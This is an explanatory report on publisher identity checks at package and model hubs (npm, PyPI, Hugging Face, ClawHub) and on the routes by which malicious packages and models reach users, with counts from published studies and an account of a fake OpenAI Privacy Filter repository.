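# Publisher identity verification and malicious models and code on public hubs

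## What publisher identity checks are and what they could prevent

A public hub is a website where people publish software packages, AI models or add-ons for AI agents for anyone to download. Hubs for software packages are called registries. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which the code-hosting company GitHub owns. The Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, the equivalent for Python, which holds roughly 9.9 million releases by its own count. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub for AI models and says it hosts over 2 million of them.

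The publisher of a release is the person, organisation or automated system that puts it on the hub. Almost anyone can publish, and some people spread programs that steal passwords or open a back door into the user's computer. A publisher identity check ties an account to something outside the hub, such as a mailbox, a web domain or a registered company. The hope is that people will publish less malware if they have something to lose or if the hub can recognise them when they come back. How well these checks can work depends on how the malware gets in, because some of it is released under the names of publishers who did nothing wrong.

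### How a release reaches a user's machine

A publisher on npm or PyPI registers an account, picks an unused project name, and uploads files under that name with a version number. Each upload must include proof that it comes from the account. A person can log in by hand, preferably with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof, such as a code or hardware key, besides the password. A program instead uses a token, a secret string that replaces the login. Many projects publish through a release pipeline, an automated system that builds the code and uploads the result. For years, this meant storing a token in the pipeline. Trusted publishing, a newer method, replaces the stored token with short-lived proof of the pipeline's identity.

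Anyone who holds an access token can use it. Until the summer of 2026, a thief with a leaked npm token that bypasses two-factor authentication (2FA) could take over the whole account, create more tokens and add a new maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Those actions now require a live 2FA prompt. A thief can still use such a token to publish directly, but GitHub expects to remove this ability around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

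For most of their history, the registries published new releases without anyone checking them. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) compared npm, PyPI and RubyGems and found little or no review of new packages at any of them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now scans each new package before anyone can install it, usually within about five minutes, and then releases it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

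To install a package, a developer types one command with the package's name and needs no account. The installer fetches that package, everything it depends on, and everything those packages depend on in turn. Duan and colleagues note that two popular npm packages, eslint and electron, each reuse over 100 others. One command can therefore bring in code from dozens of publishers the developer has never heard of.

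The code may also run sooner than the developer expects. Packages can carry install scripts, and npm used to run these automatically, with the user's privileges, before the developer had used the package. Version 12 of npm's installer, released in July 2026, runs them only with explicit permission. The same rule covers the build step that npm used to run automatically for packages containing native code (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). A malicious package can still act when the developer's program imports it, because importing a package runs its start-up code.

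Model hubs work in much the same way, with a repository in place of a package. The publisher creates a repository under a personal or organisation account and uploads the model's files with a description page. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every member of an organisation can contribute to its repositories, though administrators can assign narrower roles. A user's program fetches the repository by its owner and name and loads the model. Some model file formats, above all Python's pickle, can hold code as well as the model's numbers, and that code can run when a program loads the file. A repository can also hold ordinary scripts beside the model.

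The newest kind of hub distributes add-ons for AI agents. ClawHub, for example, distributes "skills" and plugins for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes a stricter publishing process than the early registries had. ClawHub confirms that the token used to upload a release is allowed to publish for the named owner, stores the release as pending, and keeps it out of search and installation until it passes automated security checks.

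### The kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

A confirmed email address is the oldest and cheapest check. npm began to require one for new packages in July 2017 because spammers were publishing thousands of packages at once, sometimes opening a fresh account for each (npm, *upcoming change*). Clicking a confirmation link proves that somebody could read that mailbox on that day. Because mailboxes are cheap, PyPI also blocks domains known for disposable addresses, which its administrators have called one of their most effective measures. Attackers responded by paying bot farms for addresses at reputable providers. After a campaign of over 160 projects in June 2024, PyPI banned two of Microsoft's mail domains, which blocked honest newcomers as well as bots (*Prohibiting Outlook email domains*, 2024). PyPI lifted the ban in 2026, once it had a better test of an address's reputation.

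A publisher can also lose control of an email address. If its domain expires, a stranger can buy the domain and receive the account's password reset emails. PyPI (2025) notes that this happened to at least one of its projects in 2022, and it no longer treats addresses at expired domains as verified.

An attacker can meet a minimum account age simply by waiting. OpenClaw's documentation for ClawHub required a publisher's GitHub account to be at least one week old, to slow abuse without shutting out legitimate contributors. A PyPI spam campaign gives some idea of how much such a rule would help. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), a spammer created the first account on 9 June 2025, another 46 two days later and 207 more on 24 June, then published 1,525 projects, starting on 26 June. A one-week minimum would have held the 207 accounts back until 1 July.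 The spammer was already waiting days before using accounts, and would presumably have waited a little longer. On ClawHub, Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign.

Linked accounts let users judge a publisher by their record on another service. npm profiles used to have a free-text field where publishers could type any GitHub or Twitter handle. GitHub replaced it with links that publishers must confirm by logging in to the other service (*Introducing even more security enhancements to npm*). Users can learn much more about a publisher from a linked GitHub account with ten years of public work than from one created last week. The links also help npm's staff return an account to its rightful owner.

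Proof of control over a web domain is the first check on this scale that can link a publisher to an organisation. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has long used this check. Sonatype, the company that runs it, gives each applicant a verification key. To publish under a name such as com.example, the applicant must add the key to the DNS records of example.com, which only the domain's controller can edit. Sonatype explains in *Why are namespaces tied to DNS (or repository hosts)?* that a person able to act for an organisation to that degree is very likely also authorised to publish for it. Users can therefore expect anything under org.apache to come from the Apache Software Foundation. Publishers without a domain can use an account at a code host instead. The owner of a look-alike domain can pass the same test, so passing it doesn't prove that a publisher represents the organisation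 its domain name suggests.

A verified badge shows that a publisher passed an earlier check, and usually adds no further proof. GitHub's badge means that an organisation has shown that it controls a domain (GitHub, *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*). Hugging Face's badge also relies on a verified domain, but *Advanced Security* lists it among the features of paid plans, so a university lab may lack a badge only because it has not paid for one. ClawHub rejects topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" so that publishers can't use them as homemade badges.

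The strongest kind, a legal identity check, ties the account to a real person or registered organisation, for example through an official document. npm, PyPI and Hugging Face let people publish without one. The package registry of Unity, the game-engine company, comes closer to requiring one. According to Unity's *How do I verify my domain using a DNS TXT record*, organisations must verify through their DUNS number, an identifier for businesses, or their domain, while individuals may skip the domain check.

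### Who published it, whose login it was, and whether it is safe

All the checks above concern who the publisher is. 2FA and short-lived credentials address a different question, whether a particular login comes from that publisher. A third question is whether the files are safe to run, and only inspecting the files, as npm's scan does, gives direct evidence about that. People often use the word "trust" for all three, and then mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

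A secure login is little evidence of a publisher's intentions. In the PyPI spam campaign, the first account had a verified address, working 2FA and a token, and it belonged to the spammer. The projects held no code, and PyPI's administrators suspected that the campaign was a rehearsal. Someone who steals a real publisher's login can also publish releases under that publisher's name. Holterhoff (2026), in *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, explains that proof that a package came from the authorised release pipeline doesn't establish that the package is safe to run. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports a compromised npm package with a valid record of origin.

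### Five routes for malicious releases

Duan and colleagues grouped attacks on registries by where they enter, and slightly broader groups are enough here.

- **Throwaway account.** The attacker opens an account, publishes malicious material and abandons the account once the hub catches it. Duan and colleagues trace this route to the registries' assumption that publishers mean well.
- **Impersonation.** The attacker publishes under a name or description that users will mistake for someone else's. With a near-identical name, the term is typosquatting. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported, a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter word for word, reached the site's trending list and delivered password-stealing malware to Windows users.
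- **Account takeover.** The attacker publishes with a legitimate publisher's stolen login or token. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread this way through npm, stealing more credentials as it went, and GitHub removed over 500 packages, by the count in GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).
- **Compromised release pipeline.** The attacker gets into the system that builds and publishes a project, which then issues the malicious release as if it were routine. Holterhoff describes a 2026 campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, in which the registry correctly gave credentials to build systems that attackers already controlled.
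- **Insider.** Someone with genuine authority over the project publishes the malicious release. The person may be a disgruntled maintainer, a new owner who took over an abandoned package, or an impostor like "Jia Tan", who spent years earning maintainer status in the compression project xz before planting a back door.

Most impersonators also use throwaway accounts, so a release that exploits another publisher's name is counted only as impersonation, to avoid counting the same harm twice. The list omits break-ins at the registry itself, which Duan and colleagues considered difficult and rare. In their study of 651 malicious packages up to 2019, typosquatting and account takeover were the most common routes.

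### Four ways a check might help

The clearest benefit of identity checks is that they make accounts harder to obtain. This hinders throwaway accounts and impersonation, and most of all campaigns that need hundreds of accounts. An attacker who needs only one account, and expects to steal a cryptocurrency wallet with it, can justify much more effort and expense to get it. The checks don't prevent account takeover, because the victim has already passed them, and if anything, stricter checks make stolen accounts more valuable.

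Identity checks can also keep banned publishers out. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub may ban an account, revoke its tokens and hide its listings, but this doesn't keep a person out if they can easily open another account. If an account requires only an email address, a banned publisher can return within minutes. A legal identity is much harder to replace, though people can borrow or buy one. Checks therefore help against repeat offenders who use throwaway accounts or impersonation, and against insiders after a first offence, but not against thieves who publish through other people's accounts.

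Helping users tell real publishers from fake ones counters only impersonation. Sonatype gives this as a reason for Maven Central's domain rule, saying that nobody wants components from someone posing as Apache or Google. Developers who type an install command don't see a badge on a web page, and neither do the automated systems that do much of the installing. Maven Central partly avoids this problem by including the verified domain in the package's name, while PyPI flags suspiciously similar names when someone creates a project (PyPI, 2025). After an account takeover, a badge does harm because it makes the thief's release look trustworthy.

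Finally, a record of the publisher's identity could deter attackers by making prosecution possible. Investigators already seek such records. Ee Durbin, an engineer at the Python Software Foundation, disclosed that the foundation received three subpoenas for PyPI user data in March and April 2023. A verified legal name would give investigators more to work with than an email address. It could help in cases involving throwaway accounts, impersonation and insiders, provided that the name is genuine and its owner lives where authorities are willing and able to prosecute. After an account takeover or a pipeline compromise, the record would identify the victim rather than the attacker.

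### Adding up the effect

These pieces combine into a simple sum. For each route, take its share of all the harm from malicious releases (*s*), the share of publishers the check covers (*c*), and the share of attacks on covered publishers that the check stops (*e*). Multiply the three, add up the routes, and subtract the harm that merely moves to another route or another hub (*D*):

**Reduction in harm = Σ (*s* × *c* × *e*) − *D***

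Suppose, with invented numbers, that throwaway accounts cause 30% of the harm and impersonation causes 20%. A hub introduces a legal identity check that covers 80% of publishers and, where it applies, stops half of the attacks of both kinds. This reduces total harm by 12% (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50) plus 8% (0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50), or 20%. If attackers then make up a quarter of that reduction by stealing accounts instead, the net reduction is 15%. The check doesn't reduce the other half of the original harm, which comes from takeovers, pipelines and insiders.

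Coverage is the easiest term to misread, because the publishers a check needs to cover differ by attack route. A check against throwaway accounts has to cover the attackers, who will not volunteer, so the relevant coverage of an optional check is close to zero however many honest publishers sign up. A check against account takeover has to cover the victims, so a rule for a few hundred heavily used projects may protect most downloads while reaching a tiny fraction of accounts. An optional badge can do some good against impersonation if the imitated organisation has one and users look for it.

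Displacing attackers to a competitor solves a hub's own problem but may leave users as a whole no safer. The share of harm attributed to each attack route also depends on how harm is measured. Counting malicious packages gives the ClawHub skills together 341 times the weight of one compromised package such as LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models. Yet according to Holterhoff, LiteLLM's malicious release was downloaded more than 119,000 times in the few hours it was available.

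## How malicious packages reach npm and PyPI

There is no settled estimate of the share of harm that arrives by each route, the first term in that sum. Two studies from 2020 sorted malicious packages by route, but their samples were small and are now old. Later counts include hundreds of thousands of packages but mostly omit the route.

### The 2020 studies

Duan and colleagues copied npm, PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's registry, and ran over a million packages through automated tests. They examined the suspicious ones by hand and reported 339 previously unreported malicious packages, 278 of which the registries confirmed and removed. The researchers then added 312 packages that others had already reported and ranked the routes attackers had used. Typosquatting ranked first, followed by account takeover and then by malicious packages whose names didn't imitate anything.

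RubyGems strongly influences that ranking because it supplied 291 of the 339 new finds, against 41 from npm and 7 from PyPI. It makes up nearly half of the combined set, although it held only about a ninth of the packages tested. The researchers also derived their tests from earlier cases, which made familiar kinds of attack easier to detect. One rule flagged names close to those of popular packages, so a typosquat was more likely to be caught than malware under an original name.

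For *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) collected the names of 469 malicious packages from advisories and security blogs. The registries had already deleted most of the files, but the researchers recovered 174 from archives and mirrors (public copies of a registry). Typosquats made up 61% of these. Infected versions of existing packages came second, and in most of those cases the researchers couldn't tell how the attacker had got in, so their figures don't separate stolen accounts from compromised pipelines.

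Packages in this collection stayed online for an average of 209 days before they were publicly reported. A few long-lived packages raise that average; the median was 67 days and the longest 1,216. Even the median probably overstates how long malware generally stays online, since a mirror has little time to copy a package that disappears within hours. The researchers recovered 90% of the known RubyGems packages but only 29% of those from npm.

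Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the 174 packages shared malicious code with another package in the collection or were linked to one as a dependency, forming 21 groups. The largest group had 36 packages, which appeared in two bursts lasting 15 and 30 minutes. If each group and each of the 17 remaining packages was a separate campaign, the collection comes from about 38 campaigns, and the largest accounts for about a fifth of the packages.

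### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2025), in *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems*, used OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware. In April 2025 it held 20,481 malware entries for npm, 8,966 for PyPI, 813 for RubyGems, and nine in total for the Java, Go and R registries. Across all six, the median since the start of 2022 was 37 new entries a week. Spread evenly over the same period, the total would be about 180 a week. The median is much lower because entries arrive in bursts, and Ruohonen and Saddiqa attribute the three largest to sweeps or clean-ups.

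Only one of those nine entries was for Java, but that is not strong evidence that Maven Central's domain rule works. The database is missing some malicious packages, since Ohm and colleagues already knew of ten on Maven Central by early 2020. The registries also differ in other ways. For example, npm and PyPI made it easy to run code during installation, which is when over half of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied ran their malicious code.

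Totals for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 60:

- GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* gives 7,197 npm malware advisories, 69% more than in 2024.
- The security firm ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious packages, up 73%, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).
- Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* puts the number of new malicious packages above 454,600, over 99% of them on npm.

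A single campaign, which Sonatype calls IndonesianFoods, put 169,538 packages on npm, 37% of Sonatype's total for the year. Amazon's researchers linked the packages to tea.xyz, which rewards open source developers with cryptocurrency, and concluded that the aim was to farm its tokens. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* attributes over 150,000 packages to a single account, which is probably wrong. Sonatype doesn't say how many accounts were involved, and SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* cites earlier reports of roughly 80,000 packages from 18 accounts.

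Those 18 accounts published an average of more than 4,000 packages each. An identity check that stopped them would have prevented more packages than GitHub had listed as malware in its entire advisory database by the end of 2025. A daily limit on how many packages each account can publish could have had much the same effect without verifying anyone's identity.

Most of the packages Sonatype counted in 2025 were a nuisance rather than a danger to the people who installed them. The company labelled 55.9% as repository abuse, which includes token farming and link spam. Another 27.5% were potentially unwanted software, such as empty packages and careless demonstrations. Only 3.9% stole secrets such as passwords and access keys.

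The total number of malicious packages can be misleading. Sonatype (2026) counted 21,764 from January to March 2026, 81% below the quarterly average for 2025, but the number that stole secrets fell only from about 4,400 a quarter to about 4,200. If npm had introduced an identity check that January, it could have cited the 81% fall as evidence that the check worked, even though almost as many packages were still stealing secrets.

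### Why the counts follow detection effort

These counts include only malicious packages that somebody has found and recorded. GitHub's annual count was highest in 2022, at 7,433 advisories, because GitHub began listing malware that year and added the historical cases.

The token-farming campaign shows how quickly one investigation can enlarge a database of malicious packages. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its researchers had flagged thousands of the campaign's packages by 7 November 2025. The next day they contacted the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that keeps a public list of malicious packages, and then began submitting their findings. Each package received a malware identifier within 30 minutes. By 12 November the researchers had found over 150,000 packages, about five times as many as Ruohonen and Saddiqa had counted across six ecosystems in more than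 three years.

Publicity may also affect how much malware is found. Ruohonen and Saddiqa found that malware entries rose along with the number of advisories and articles about malware, and they suggest that coverage prompts more people to look for it. The influence could equally run the other way, since a large discovery produces articles. Ruohonen and Saddiqa can't say how much malware remains undiscovered.

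Some malicious packages stay hidden for a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

### Hijacked packages and purpose-made ones

For identity checks, the most useful distinction is between packages an attacker created and genuine packages an attacker hijacked. A few recent datasets make this distinction. OpenSourceMalware, a malware database, tags account takeovers separately, but the tag also covers compromised pipelines. Its report *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) covers January to mid-May 2026. Takeovers made up less than 10% of each week's reports for most of the first quarter. They jumped in March, when a group called TeamPCP began a series of attacks, and surged in May with the group's Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. The measured share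 of takeovers therefore depends heavily on the months covered.

OpenSourceMalware describes most of the remaining packages as typosquats or cases of dependency confusion. In dependency confusion, an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's installers may fetch it instead. One attacker using three publisher aliases tried this on npm in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026). The attacker published the packages under organisation names that mirrored those of real companies. A domain check on organisation names would target this kind of impersonation directly, but Sonatype notes that npm does not require one.

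*npm Account Takeovers are a Growing Malware Trend* (Gile, 2026), from the security firm Endor Labs, reports 1,241 npm packages "confirmed to be malicious" in 2025, 15.3 times as many as in 2024. The wording is loose, but these are apparently hijacked packages, because the article is about takeovers and gives a figure of only 18 for PyPI. If so, they made up about 17% of the npm malware in GitHub's count for the year, 12% of ReversingLabs' count and 0.3% of Sonatype's. These percentages are rough because the datasets use different rules, but they show how much the share depends on which total is used. Gile calls takeovers a "minute percentage" of malware attacks but argues that their impact is outsized.

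A malicious package's download count is a poor substitute for a label recording whether it was hijacked. OpenSourceMalware treats a high count as an imperfect sign of hijacking, but only 31.6% of the compromised npm packages in Gile's data had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. A worm publishes to whatever packages its victims maintain, including those that hardly anyone uses.

A package's history is a better guide to whether it was attacked. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts an npm package as attacked only if at least three clean versions appeared 30 days or more before the first malicious one. This rule would misclassify packages from attackers who publish harmless versions first and wait, a tactic OpenSourceMalware says is becoming more common.

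Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, found that malicious code made up over 90% of the lines in 43% of the malicious package files they studied. These packages contained little besides that code and the standard set-up files. A hijacked release, by contrast, usually includes the genuine program as well, because the attacker wants it to pass as an ordinary update.

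### Counting releases and counting installs

Attackers who hijack an existing package can reach the people who already use it, instead of having to attract users to a new malicious one. In August 2026, a worm compromised hundreds of npm packages, some with over 150 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog's *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026).

An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference in reach can matter. Suppose a registry has 1,000 malicious releases in a year. Throwaway accounts publish 950 of them, with 100 installs each, and the other 50 are hijacked releases with 20,000 installs each. The registry introduces an identity check that stops 80% of the releases from throwaway accounts and none of the hijacked ones.

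| Invented example | Releases | Installs per release | Total installs | Releases stopped | Installs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway accounts | 950 | 100 | 95,000 | 760 | 76,000 |
| Hijacked packages | 50 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,095,000 | 760 (76%) | 76,000 (7%) |

The check removes 76% of the malicious releases but only about 7% of the malicious installs, because throwaway accounts are responsible for 95% of the releases and only 9% of the installs. A check that instead stopped 80% of the hijackings and none of the throwaway accounts would remove just 4% of the releases but 73% of the installs. A registry that compared the two checks by releases would therefore choose the one that removes far fewer installs.

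The result depends on how many times more installs a hijacked release gets than a purpose-made one. In the example, the ratio is 200 to one. There are 19 times as many purpose-made releases, so at a ratio of 19 to one the two groups would account for equal numbers of installs.

Real cases fall on both sides of that line. The eight packages that Arghire describes averaged 5,000 downloads each. If 5,000 replaces the 100, the identity check would prevent 66% of installs. If LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads replace the 20,000, it would prevent about 1%. Both cases made the news because they were unusual, so neither is a sensible estimate of the average.

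### Data that would replace the invented numbers

To measure how widely a malicious version spread, download figures would have to cover only that version while it was available, but published figures often cover the whole package. Duan and colleagues counted 776 million downloads across four hijacked packages, but they point out that this total includes harmless versions. One of the four, rest-client, accounted for 114 million. When the researchers checked records from a large internet provider, they found ten lookups of a domain used by the rest-client malware in August 2019, the month of the attack. One provider's records cover only part of the internet, and the attack may have reached machines that never contacted the domain. Still, the gap between 114 million downloads and ten lookups is so large that the download figure is almost useless for estimating how many machines the malware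 reached.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users affected by a malicious package. Build systems inflate the count by fetching the same package repeatedly, but people can also install from mirrors without the registry recording it. Guo and colleagues found that one mirror, run by Tsinghua University, still held 89% of the malicious packages they looked for.

The harm from each install also varies. About three quarters of the information-stealing packages that Duan and colleagues examined took less sensitive details, such as usernames and IP addresses. Stealing a publishing token can do far more damage because the thief can use it to hijack other packages.

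To assign each release to a route, researchers would need the registry's own records of the account's age, the kind of login or token that published the release, and which accounts appeared to belong to the same person. With those records, they could distinguish a stolen token from a compromised pipeline, which OpenSourceMalware's tags do not allow. The records would be less useful for identifying insiders, whose logins are genuine.

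Researchers would also need the packages themselves, which registries delete after disclosure. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) lists eleven published malware datasets, but only five offer downloadable npm code with its version and year. The largest of the five has 2,113 package versions.

Finally, someone would have to estimate how much malware goes unnoticed. The direct way is to thoroughly inspect a random sample of packages, including ones that look harmless. Malicious packages are probably so rare among the millions on npm that the sample would have to be very large. A separate sample of new packages from new accounts would be more manageable and would cover the group that a registration check is meant to stop.

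## Malicious files on model hubs and the accounts that published them

Studies have found a few hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, compared with hundreds of thousands of malicious packages on npm. Because there were so few models, researchers could examine the files individually and, in some cases, publish the names of the accounts that uploaded them. Many of the uploads look like tests by other security researchers. The counts don't include the most conspicuous attack of 2026.

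### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. The publisher saves them to a file, and a user's program loads the file to rebuild the model. Many publishers use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving almost any kind of object.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). Some instructions fetch a Python function by name and call it. Legitimate models rely on this because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that constructs it. But the file can name almost any function, including one that runs commands on the user's computer, and that function runs during loading, before the user has asked the model to do anything.

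Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a text header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. *CryptoTensors* (2025) includes a diagram of this layout. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file does not execute code from it. This protects users regardless of who published the file, which no identity check can do. However, the format covers only the weights file, and a repository can still hold a harmful script beside safe weights.

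Safetensors also doesn't store a model's architecture or the state of a training run, so some developers stay with pickle, as Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) point out in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest measurement of how many repositories contain pickle-based files. It found at least one in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had over 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, and older ones are more likely to date from before safetensors became widely used.

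Well-known publishers also use pickle. Qin and colleagues' data include pickle-based files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. A hub that banned the format would block files from some of its best-known publishers.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, now by default loads a pickle file only if it uses only functions on a short approved list. When Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 of them (15%) contained a model that broke this rule. Some libraries turn the protection off so that such models will load, which leaves users to rely on scanners or the publisher's reputation. Hugging Face scans files with its own tools and those of outside security firms, but hub scanners miss some malicious files.

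### Four counts of malicious models

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic count of malicious models. They studied a copy of Hugging Face hosted by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their software took model files apart without running them, extracted suspicious code, and traced what that code would do, such as reading private data and sending it elsewhere. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand. In just over three months, they found 91 malicious models among 705,991 repositories.

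They also examined 176,386 datasets, because a dataset could include a script that ran automatically when a user loaded it. Only 6,578 had such a script, and nine of the scripts were malicious. One stole passwords from the Chrome browser. Hugging Face was already planning to stop running these scripts unless the user explicitly allowed it.

Casey and colleagues loaded the model files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories as of March 2024 and recorded what each file did. They found 14 malicious files among 12,973. Nine contained the same code for a back door, a hidden connection that could let someone else control the machine. The other five did little or no damage. Three opened a web browser and displayed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!".

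The most recent figures come from Ali and Case (2026), *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They ran each model in an isolated environment and recorded its requests to the operating system. Their main scan covered models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and they continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. They also checked 40,000 models on two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle, and found nothing malicious.

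| Count of Hugging Face uploads | Examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 model repositories | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

These rates don't form a trend because the studies counted different things. Zhao and colleagues' total includes 133,058 repositories with no model in them, Casey and colleagues counted files in popular repositories, and Ali and Case looked at new uploads. The two 2024 studies may also have counted some of the same uploads, since the back-door code that Casey and colleagues reproduce appears to match code Zhao and colleagues found in a repository called baller10.

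Casey and colleagues also inspected a random sample of 383 models by hand to estimate what their tool had missed, and found nothing malicious. This result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.8%. Their tool had already found a rate of 0.1%, so the sample could easily have missed several times as much malware as the tool found.

The security firm Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's public repositories, reports a much larger number in *4M Models Scanned* (2025). By April 2025 it had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Those are warnings about risky features, and most such warnings are probably false alarms. When Ali and Case ran four other scanning tools on 10,000 models, the tools flagged 565 between them, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious.

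### Who uploaded them

Ali and Case classify only two of their first 41 malicious models, and two of the next 105, as real malware. They list the repository names of the first 41, and at least 35 contain "bypass", "test" or "poc" (proof of concept). Someone trying to infect strangers would be unlikely to label a file as a scanner bypass, so these models presumably came from researchers demonstrating weaknesses in the hub's defences. Two accounts uploaded 15 of the 41 models, and seven accounts uploaded 28.

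A name can't establish whether a model is a security test or an attack. Of the two models that Ali and Case class as real malware, one has "test" in its name. It collected details about the computer and sent them to an outside server. The other, which opened a remote-control connection, came from an account called LQCTestingSpace. When Ali and Case detected it, it had been up for three days and had 108 recorded downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Ali and Case judged the models by their behaviour, but a security team's exercise can behave exactly like an attack.

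The download figures don't help much either. When Ali and Case found the 41 models, 35 had no downloads, and the most downloaded, with 192, was labeled a proof of concept in its name. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads.

The two real cases from the later scan look more like ordinary crime. One model posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. The other posed as a version of Meta's Llama and tried to steal login details. Its publisher's name, afdafdfsd, suggests a throwaway account. Ali and Case's first list gives the age of each repository but not of the account behind it, so it's unclear whether a minimum account age would have stopped any of those repositories from being published.

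Zhao and colleagues also found researchers' tests among their 91 models. Ten malicious models came from an account called star23, which labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. They still connected to outside servers and would have handed over control of the user's machine. One of them, baller10, has a name similar to that of an earlier account, baller423, which no longer exists, and its code resembles that of a model baller423 had published. Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible connection. If one person ran both accounts, the publisher came back under a new name, which a legal identity check might have prevented. But somebody else could have copied the code.

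None of the cases these researchers describe involves a hijacked account, whereas on npm, account takeovers have compromised some of the most popular packages. Zhao and colleagues do list takeover and the reuse of abandoned names as risks, and for takeover they cite a 2023 report of more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face access tokens. Ali and Case were less likely to find a takeover because they selected newly uploaded models, so their scan might have missed a file that an attacker replaced in an old, trusted repository.

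Ali and Case's two scans found four cases of real malware in 329,164 models, so a mandatory identity check would burden the publishers of about 82,000 models for each real case the scans caught. Even if the check stopped all four, the number of malicious models would fall by only 3%, from 146 to 142, as long as the researchers kept uploading their tests. If the check deterred the researchers but none of the criminals, the number would fall by 97% and users would be no safer.

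### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In May 2026, a malicious repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The attack used no malicious model file. The fullest account is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, the AI security firm that reported the attack.

The attackers copied OpenAI's description, including its link to OpenAI's documentation, but they told users to download the repository and run a script that came with it. The script first displayed what looked like the normal output of a model being prepared. On Windows, it then downloaded and ran a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord logins, and took screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without any visible sign.

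The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks these figures were "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The number of real victims is unknown, since a genuine download did harm only if the user then ran the script on a Windows machine.

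Some of the accounts that had liked the repository also followed a second publisher, anthfu. On 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter, anthfu uploaded six repositories with names based on well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same web address. HiddenLayer also found that the attackers shared a server with an earlier npm campaign, and thinks the two may be linked.

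Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run files from the repository on Windows to disconnect the computer, preferably wipe it, and replace every password and access key stored on it.

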